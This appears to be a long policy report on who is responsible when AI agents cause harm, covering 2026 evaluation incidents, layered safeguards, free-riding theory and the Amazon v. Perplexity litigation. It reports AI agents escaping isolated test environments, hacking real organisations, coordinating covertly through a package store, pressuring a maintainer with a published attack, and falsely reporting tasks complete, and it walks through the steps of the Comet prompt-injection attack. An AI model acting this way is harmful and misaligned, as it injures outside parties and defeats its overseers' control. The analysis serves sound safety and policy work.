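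Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was specific to one model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These differences are harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning usually described its tool results as fabricated, which they were, and the newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested. Either suspicion could have changed what a model did.

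When Opus 5 and Astra stopped, they mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on opening a GitHub account because of a CAPTCHA. The sites were simulated, but the result suggests that a site operator's ordinary sign-up checks can stop an agent when its training does not.

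Anthropic's own analysis of the transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved actions affecting real people and organisations. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

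OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and meant them to work separately. They could reach only one service, a store of software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in it that let them onto the internet, and they used the store as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also found publicly exposed login details for accounts on four other services and used those accounts, as OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July.

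OpenAI had more safeguards than any other party involved, but most were off during the test. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran the test without the classifiers that block risky hacking in its public products. It also left out the production harness, the usual system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and the software that automatically reviews an agent's actions. In a later test, the production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already had monitors for models' reasoning, but they didn't cover this evaluation. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

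Those figures come from the company that left the safeguards off, and OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that no effective gate existed.

The isolated environment was switched on but failed. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity crashed the package store in early July, the security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of that response didn't know what the messages meant. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board.

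One exchange on that board resembles a confirmation prompt that the wrong party answered. An agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. No person had approved anything, and the second agent had no more authority than the first. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals didn't bind the others.

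Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI was alerted to suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the intrusion a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had tried to use a model from a leading US laboratory while fighting the intruder, but the developer's restrictions on hacking got in the way. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to defend itself against the attacking agents, which were running without their safeguards.

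### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

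All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner. Evidently neither company had confirmed that the environment was offline before a model with its hacking safeguards off began to work. The false statement also gave the model a reason to treat whatever it found online as part of the exercise.

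Anthropic published a longer assessment in September. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. PyPI blocks some disposable email services, but the model found one it didn't block and used it to open an account. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a legitimate target.

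A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped attacking once it identified its surroundings as real. But when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue, and that the models shared the fault. Anthropic had first attributed the problem to the environment, which the partner had built, but now attributed part of it to training, which is Anthropic's own responsibility.

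Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have worked. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic examined in depth, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them. A check that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes. For example, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI upload because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

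Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure did not know that anyone had broken in, and the earliest of those intrusions dated from April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

### Agents outside laboratory tests

The case closest to ordinary browsing is an attack on Perplexity's Comet that researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated in August 2025. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which a stranger had hidden instructions in a comment. Comet followed the instructions and looked up the user's email address, had a one-time login code sent to it, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

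Reddit received a reply from a logged-in user, Gmail showed a logged-in user their own mail, and Perplexity's login page sent its code to the right address. Each site could have blocked its step, but nothing in that step alone gave it a reason to. Only the browser, Comet, handled the whole sequence, and it didn't ask the user before reading the mail or posting the reply. Nobody lost an account, because Brave's researchers had planted the comment. A real victim might have learned of the theft only when the login stopped working. Perplexity changed Comet after Brave reported the flaw, but Brave found the fix incomplete.

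In a real incident in 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainer kept the code out of the library, but he had no control over what the agent published elsewhere. Whoever started the agent could have required approval before it published anything.

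*Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, examined OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some behaving normally and others trying to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

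In one case, someone who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and the agent wiped its own email setup to protect the secret. The study lists five parties that might be at fault, without choosing between them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted who could give it orders, the developers of the software that let it run any command, and the company that trained the model. Each except the agent could have prevented the damage with a modest change, so none of them stands out as the one who should have.

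The researchers set up these agents to find failures, so the eleven cases don't indicate how common such failures are. They do show a problem that was absent from the laboratory incidents. An agent that takes messages from many people needs to know whose instructions to follow, and a confirmation prompt is useless if the agent sends it to the wrong person.

### Four kinds of gap

Most of the cases fit one of four patterns, and several fit more than one.

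| Gap | Clearest case | Why the action went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each party relied on another to check | Anthropic and its testing partner | Neither confirmed that the exercise was offline |
| No party had the whole picture | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face saw an intruder it couldn't identify; OpenAI had the agents' records but no monitor reading them |
| The gate was optional and switched off | AISI's July test | AISI had disabled the classifiers and opened the network |
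| The harmed party had no relationship with the agent's maker | The matplotlib maintainer | He could reject the code but had no say over the agent |

hCaptcha's results fit none of them well. Its testers hadn't switched anything off, and the companies running the agents received the requests directly. Their gates were simply weak or missing. The Comet case is similar at the browser and a case of partial information at the sites. If a company already has the whole picture and no gate, sharing more information with it won't help.

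The first gap is the easiest to close. One of the two companies has to be responsible for checking that the exercise is offline, and it has to test the connection instead of trusting the paperwork. Partners must now meet requirements set by Anthropic before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Similarly, before a business trusts a supplier's assurance that an agent can't delete files, it could have the agent try a forbidden deletion.

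Partial information is harder to fix because the parties holding it may not know about each other. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half of the explanation for at least three days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Information was also split within OpenAI, between the team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who handled the outage in July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

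The most common gap in these cases is a gate that someone has switched off, but that partly reflects where the cases come from. Laboratories disable safeguards to measure dangerous abilities, and they keep full transcripts and have recently been publishing what goes wrong. Testers may well have good reasons to turn off one gate, but their mistake was to do so without strengthening another. The three organisations have mostly responded by adding gates of a different kind. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing monitors that can block an action during a run. OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Users of products such as Claude Code also switch gates off, and private users rarely have a security team watching the traffic.

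The fourth gap appears in nearly all the incidents. The GitHub maintainer, Hugging Face, the matplotlib maintainer and the operators of the systems that installed the PyPI package had no part in setting up the agents that affected them. They hadn't agreed to any terms, chosen any permissions or seen any confirmation prompt. They controlled only their own defences, and better contracts between a developer and its testing partner would protect them only indirectly. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is unsettled whether they can recover their losses from anyone.

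These defences did better than the laboratories' safeguards in two of the cases: a maintainer refused the malicious code, and Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI did. This supports giving sites and their operators a real part in checking agents. However, cases are more likely to become public when the outsider notices. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered learned of it only because Anthropic later reviewed its transcripts, and someone running an open-source agent at home may keep no transcripts to review.

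## Whether several checks make each party less careful

The laboratories' response to the 2026 incidents and the cyber security agencies' advice both rely on one check catching what another misses. That reasoning assumes that each company keeps its own check as good as it would be if the other companies had none.

### What three gates let through

Suppose a planted review leads an agent to change a delivery address. The change has to get past the model developer's filter, the browser's confirmation prompt and the pet shop's login check, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more likely, one in 1,000 harmful changes would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 100 in 1,000 with a single check.

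Suppose that a fifth of each gate's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. For example, the agent's model and the models behind the checks might belong to one family and classify the same disguised instruction as harmless. That cause alone defeats all three gates in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of cases. The remaining misses, 8% at each gate, coincide in 0.08³ of cases, or about 0.05%. The total is about 2%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent gates, and a fourth gate with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

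Carelessness can also cancel the gain from having several checks. If each of the three companies relaxes until its check misses half of all harmful actions, 12.5% get through, which is more than one careful check would let through.

| Gates | Each gate misses | Misses with a common cause | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | – | 10% |
| Three | 10% | None | 0.1% |
| Three | 10% | A fifth | 2% |
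| Three | 10% | Half | 5% |
| Three | 20% | None | 0.8% |
| Three | 50% | None | 12.5% |
| Three | 50% | A fifth | 16.4% |

Three gates would do worse than one only if the companies became much less careful. If the gates miss independently, the break-even miss rate is about 46% at each gate. If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, it is about 37%. A common cause can make all three gates miss the same thing even when every company is careful.

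AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. These models come from three different companies, so buying the checker from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. It probably still helps, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

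Forecasting differs from spotting a planted instruction, so the share of missed attacks that models have in common could be higher or lower. Chrome's planner and the model that vets it, both built with Gemini, might miss some of the same attacks. Staufer and colleagues warn more generally that dependence on three model families creates potential single points of failure, including when a new version is less safe. A shop's rule that every address change needs a fresh login doesn't have that weakness, because no model applies it.

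### The volunteer's dilemma

Even a diligent company may leave checking to others. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which any one player can provide something everybody wants, but a player who does so ends up worse off than the others, and if nobody volunteers, everyone loses.

Applied to agents, there are n parties, and each gains b if at least one of them checks a harmful action. Checking costs c, which is less than b. Let q be the chance that any one party skips the check. A party that checks gets b − c for certain. A party that skips gets b, unless all the others skip as well. If everyone behaves alike, these two payoffs have to be equal, since otherwise every party would prefer the same option. This gives:

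```
b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))
q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))
chance that nobody checks = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))
```

Suppose checking costs a fifth of what it saves. A party on its own then always checks. With two parties, each checks 80% of the time, and nobody checks in 4% of cases. With three, each checks 55% of the time, and nobody checks in 9% of cases. With five, the figures are 33% and 13%. Each party can still expect only b − c, the same as if it checked every time, so it gains nothing from having the others there.

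The game also has solutions in which one party always checks and the others never do. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that somebody is then certain to check. But parties that choose separately can't tell which of them should check. Naming the responsible party in advance would settle that.

Several of the game's assumptions don't fit agents. In the game one check is enough, but real gates miss things, so a second check still adds some protection. The players also choose once and at the same moment, but a company builds its gate into software that runs for months, and it can read other companies' documentation or sign a contract with them. The assumption that players can't see what the others have done fits fairly well. The pet shop, for example, usually doesn't know whether the browser asked the user to confirm the order.

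The assumption that everyone has the same costs and benefits fails most clearly. A mistaken order costs the shop far more than it costs the model developer. A company won't run a check that costs it more than it gains, however many others there are.

Experiments support only part of the theory. Kopányi-Peuker gave 648 people a single chance to volunteer, at a personal cost of €5 or €8, to earn each member of their group €10. In groups of three with the lower cost, 31% of people volunteered, close to the formula's prediction, and a third of the groups had no volunteer. At the higher cost, 59% of groups of three had no volunteer, while the formula predicted 72%. But people in larger groups volunteered more than predicted at almost every size and cost, and every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017)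 also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer. These experiments give little support to the prediction that adding parties makes it more likely that nobody acts, and more support to the prediction that each individual does less. However, an agent's action usually passes through only a handful of companies, and Kopányi-Peuker's groups of about that size often had no volunteer.

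### Unequal parties and many hands

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian allows for parties with different costs and benefits. The result depends on how their efforts combine. If the strongest effort decides the outcome, or if the efforts add up, only the party with the most to gain per unit of cost makes any effort, and the others free-ride on it. If the weakest effort decides the outcome, everyone makes only as much effort as the party with the least to gain, because doing more would waste money.

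Agents create both situations. Three checks in a row resemble the case where the strongest effort determines the outcome, since any one of them can stop the address change. But an agent may have several routes to the same result, such as a delete tool and a browser, and protection is only as good as it is on the least guarded route.

Free riding can also leave the work with the wrong party. Suppose a bad order costs a shop $50 and a browser vendor $2 in lost goodwill, and the same amount of checking would cost the shop $5 and the vendor $1. The shop would gain ten times what it spends and the vendor only twice what it spends, so the shop does all the checking, although the vendor could do it for a fifth of the price. Varian's remedy here is to charge the cost of failure to the party that can prevent it most cheaply. For weakest-link cases, the remedy is to set a standard of care and penalize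 anyone who falls below it.

The order of decisions also matters. A party that commits first can choose to make no effort and leave the work to the other. Reliability falls when the party that makes no effort is the one with more to gain. Terms of service that assign monitoring to users may be an example of such a commitment.

Free riding is extreme in Varian's model because one party's effort can fully replace another's. A login check can't fully replace an injection filter, since each catches things the other would miss. Real companies would therefore be more likely to check somewhat less carefully than to stop checking altogether.

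Parties can free-ride more easily when nobody can trace a failure afterwards. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty of tracing responsibility the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official's own contribution rather than concluding that nobody was responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, later applied the problem to software, which many people and suppliers build together.

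The problem of many hands worsens the volunteer's dilemma, because a company that expects to escape blame after harm occurs gains less from checking beforehand, which lowers b in the formula. If the cost of checking rises from a fifth of the benefit to half of it, the chance that none of three parties checks rises from 9% to 35%.

### What people do when others are also checking

The best-known evidence comes from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an emergency and recorded who helped. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Diffusion of Responsibility*, 85% of participants helped when they thought nobody else had heard the emergency, 62% when they thought one other person had, and 31% when they thought four others had.

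More witnesses didn't necessarily leave the victim worse off. Each session had only one real participant, as Kopányi-Peuker notes, so the experiment couldn't measure whether anyone in a real group would have helped. As a rough estimate, if two people each help 62% of the time, independently of each other, at least one helps in 86% of cases. With five people who each help 31% of the time, at least one helps in 84% of cases. On this estimate, the extra witnesses would have barely changed the victim's chance of getting help.

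In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled several decades of such experiments. They confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies, which are easier to recognise as emergencies. That exception may not apply to a changed delivery address, which does not look like an emergency.

Studies of people who check machines are closer to the case of agents. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected only a team score made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than those working alone. As a result, pairs found no more failures than one person working alone. For example, if someone who would catch 90% of failures alone catches a quarter fewer with a partner, they miss 32.5%.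 Two such people working independently would both miss 10.6% of failures, slightly more than the 10% that one of them would miss alone.

However, when paired participants expected feedback on their own performance, each checked about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs regained their advantage.

Knowing what the first checker found can also make the second less careful. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. The second inspector spent less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but neither inspector reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments. But Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people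 working alone, and another study in which people proofread less carefully after a highly reliable colleague.

This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to send sites more information. If a browser tells the pet shop that the user has confirmed an order, the shop can more easily recognise wanted orders. But the shop may also stop checking for unwanted ones, including those the user approved without reading.

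Hospitals have the most experience with compulsory second checks. According to Human Reliability (2024), Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses complied with mandatory double checks of medicines more than 90% of the time, but the second check was truly independent in only 1% of administrations. The mandatory checks had no significant association with errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, there were slightly fewer errors, perhaps because they had a reason for doubt. However, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double checks with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, though it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to prefer two checks to one. A log that records two approvals for a payment, like a medicine chart with two signatures, could hide the fact that the second check wasn't independent.

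### Teams of AI agents

AI models also check less in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient below $1,000. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize patients over costs.

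With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they found, and sometimes treated fixing them as another agent's job. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

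The researchers then tried several remedies. Making agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification.

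The failure of shared responsibility is the result most relevant to guidance that asks every party to take care, but the evidence has limits. In a second task, building a news recommender, the team of Mythos Preview agents scored only 3 points lower than the single agent, and the lack of checking explained the gap less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The agents also shared a manager and a workspace, which made it easy to appoint a lead, whereas browser vendors and site operators can't edit each other's code.

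### Whether companies behave the same way

All of these experiments tested people or AI agents, not companies. A company may relax less, because it sets the rules of its gate in advance, and program code applies them to the fiftieth order exactly as it did to the first. When a company does relax, it may do so more deliberately. A firm that calculates what each check costs and saves fits Varian's model better than a nurse does. It would free-ride by setting a loose threshold, assigning fewer engineers or never building the gate.

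Field evidence on organisations is much thinner. The closest debate is about nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American power plants came under pressure to hire more guards, and Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the plants less safe. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons. A single event can defeat all the safeguards, people shirk when they know others are also keeping watch, and organisations take more risks because they feel protected. The third reason would apply to a company that gave its agent access to the accounts folder because the agent now had a confirmation prompt.

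Norman adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of their jobs, as office staff do when they prop open a locked door. Norman also cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have done better, but one crash can't establish that.

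Computer models also show that the danger is possible. In *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), Cheng derived a case in which adding backups makes a system less reliable because of free riding. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Neither study can establish how often this happens. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn mentions interviews suggesting that new security measures had harmed guard forces at some American plants. Bunn also points out that Sagan's argument doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards.

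The evidence from payments and cloud computing is also inconclusive. Capital One could have misconfigured its firewall even without a partner to rely on. Among the incidents with AI agents, those involving Anthropic and its testing partner come closest to the pattern, but Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding, which isn't quite the same as deciding to leave the work to someone else.

### When layers still help

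Defenders of layered checks can accept most of this and reply that the problem is how organisations run the checks. In their view, layering helps if each check has an owner who tests it separately from the others and reports what it misses.

Both the theory and the experiment with agent teams support assigning ownership. The owner has to be a specific company, preferably a specific team within it.

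Testing a gate alone matters because the other gates can hide its failure. If three independent gates each miss 10% of the harmful actions they receive, then 100 of every 1,000 reach the second gate, ten reach the third and one gets through. If the third gate breaks completely, ten get through instead of one. That is still only 1% of the harmful actions, and the company might attribute the extra nine to bad luck. A test that sent harmful actions straight to the third gate would expose the fault at once. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, as Cymek describes. A pet shop could try to change the address on a dummy account without a fresh login, and a browser vendor could test its confirmation prompt with a model that proposes a forbidden purchase.

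Testing each check separately doesn't reveal causes of failure that the checks share. To find those, the companies need to run the same attacks against every check and count how often the checks fail together. Anthropic did part of this within its own products when it tested browser attacks with its safeguards off and then with auto mode on.

Reporting misses to each party would give it the kind of individual feedback that restored the pairs' advantage in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. If the shop cancels an order because an agent changed the address, the browser vendor and the model developer should learn that they missed the change. At present they often won't, because without request signing the shop may not know that an agent was involved or where to send the report. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their failures quiet, so they may share them only through a neutral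 body or when a contract or law requires it.

Gaps between gates remain a difficulty for the layered view. The owner of a single gate is responsible only for that gate, whereas the safety lead in the agent teams was responsible for the whole result and could change anyone's work. Three owners could each pass their own tests while a planted review still got through by a route that none of them covered. Making one company responsible for an effect, such as every change of delivery address at the shop, would come closer to the arrangement that worked. But the other companies would then know who was going to catch their mistakes, so they would still need to have their own gates tested.

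## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A company assigned to catch every change of delivery address has little reason to do it well if someone else pays when it misses one. Rules about who pays for harm therefore influence which companies check for it, even when the rules don't cover checking.

### The cheapest preventer

Many arguments about liability for agents rest on legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it would prevent. Varian's remedy for free riding applies the same principle.

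The figures below are invented. Suppose agents place a million orders at pet shops. In 500 of them, a planted review redirects the parcel, at a loss of $80 each, or $40,000 in total. In another 1,000, the agent orders ten bags instead of one, and sorting out each mistake costs $30, or $30,000 in total. If users take eight seconds to read each order, as in Yan's study, and their time is worth $15 an hour, reading all the orders costs about $33,000.

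| Mistake | Who checks, and how | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected parcel | Shop asks for a fresh login | $6,000 | $36,000 | $30,000 |
| Redirected parcel | Browser asks about new addresses | $15,000 | $24,000 | $9,000 |
| Redirected parcel | Developer trains against injection | $24,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Redirected parcel | Users read every order | $33,000 | $20,000 | −$13,000 |
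| Extra bags | Shop holds unusually large orders | $18,000 | $21,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra bags | Browser compares order with request | $5,000 | $24,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra bags | Developer trains on quantities | $12,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra bags | Users read every order | $33,000 | $18,000 | −$15,000 |

On these figures, the shop should pay for redirected parcels and the browser vendor for extra bags. Together their checks would save $49,000. Reading an order once could catch either mistake, so if users paid for both, they would spend $33,000 on reading to prevent $38,000 of losses, and save only $5,000. Once the shop and the browser vendor are checking, only $10,000 of losses remain, and reading every order is no longer worth the users' time.

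Whoever the law first makes liable for a loss is likely to keep bearing it, because a million customers can't negotiate with a pet shop, and the shop usually has no contract with the company behind the agent. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the initial liability rule wouldn't affect precautions if people could bargain for free. In that case, customers who bore the loss would pay the shop to add a login check.

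Courts also don't have ready figures for the cost of a harm or the cost of preventing it. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier question, which is who is in the best position to compare those costs and act on the result. This test usually favours making a company pay rather than a user, because a company sees thousands of similar orders and can change its software once for all of them. The test doesn't settle which company should pay, and the answer may change as models improve or site operators learn to recognise agents.

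### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit about browser agents concerns who may access a website, not who pays for a bad order. But to rule on it, judges had to decide who is acting when an agent clicks.

The dispute began before Comet existed. In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity's agents had earlier shopped through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which risked making returns difficult for customers. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies had settled terms. Amazon then detected Comet's agent in its store in August 2025. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Neither technical blocks nor the letter kept Comet out.

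Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what Amazon had authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) favoured Amazon. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke another company's access even when users had willingly shared their logins. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied that approach to AI agents before this dispute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' accounts until trial. She thought the question was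 close but found that Amazon was likely to win. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that a user's permission might not protect an agent's maker once the site has forbidden agents. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) closely follows the court's reasoning, which began with how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser on the user's computer then sends the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

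The judges next considered whether Perplexity was using the agent to access Amazon's computers itself. They decided that the user accesses them, with the agent's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but this did not amount to access. The agent could not be the one accessing the computers either, because the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

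The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The Californian claim was likely to fail for the same reason as the federal one.

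Before granting an injunction, a court must also weigh the harm to each side, and the judges again sided with Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, including the risk that the agent would miss the best price. They weren't convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns either.

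### What the ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit judges decided only what "access" means under computer-crime law, on the facts then before them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their statement that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges expressly didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and other civil wrongs. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Perplexity must pay when a user's agent orders ten bags.

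The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly, as Google's servers may when Gemini Spark uses its remote browser. The ruling therefore gives companies a legal reason to run agents on the user's computer, where sites have the most trouble telling agents from people. That may be good for users' freedom to choose software, but it makes stricter checks on agents harder for shops to apply.

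In a petition asking the judges to reconsider, which MLex (2026) summarised on 18 August, Amazon argued that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" the rogue actions of agents. This resembles Calabresi's argument, but Amazon used it to claim a right to exclude agents and did not offer to pay for the harm it failed to prevent. In the invented example, a shop is best placed to stop redirected parcels but not extra bags. The court rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

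Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that turned towards contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. This could matter because the ruling depended on the servers' behavior. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so it didn't decide the final outcome.

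A contract claim has some chance of success. In a dispute between LinkedIn and a company called hiQ, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat collecting public data from LinkedIn as hacking. Ropes & Gray note that a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

Amazon's customers agreed to its terms. A footnote in the August ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for users, and Amazon told people who sent Meta's Muse to its store that using the agent breached terms "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that if anyone is breaching the terms, it is the customers and not Perplexity. That would leave Amazon with the unattractive option of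 suing its own customers.

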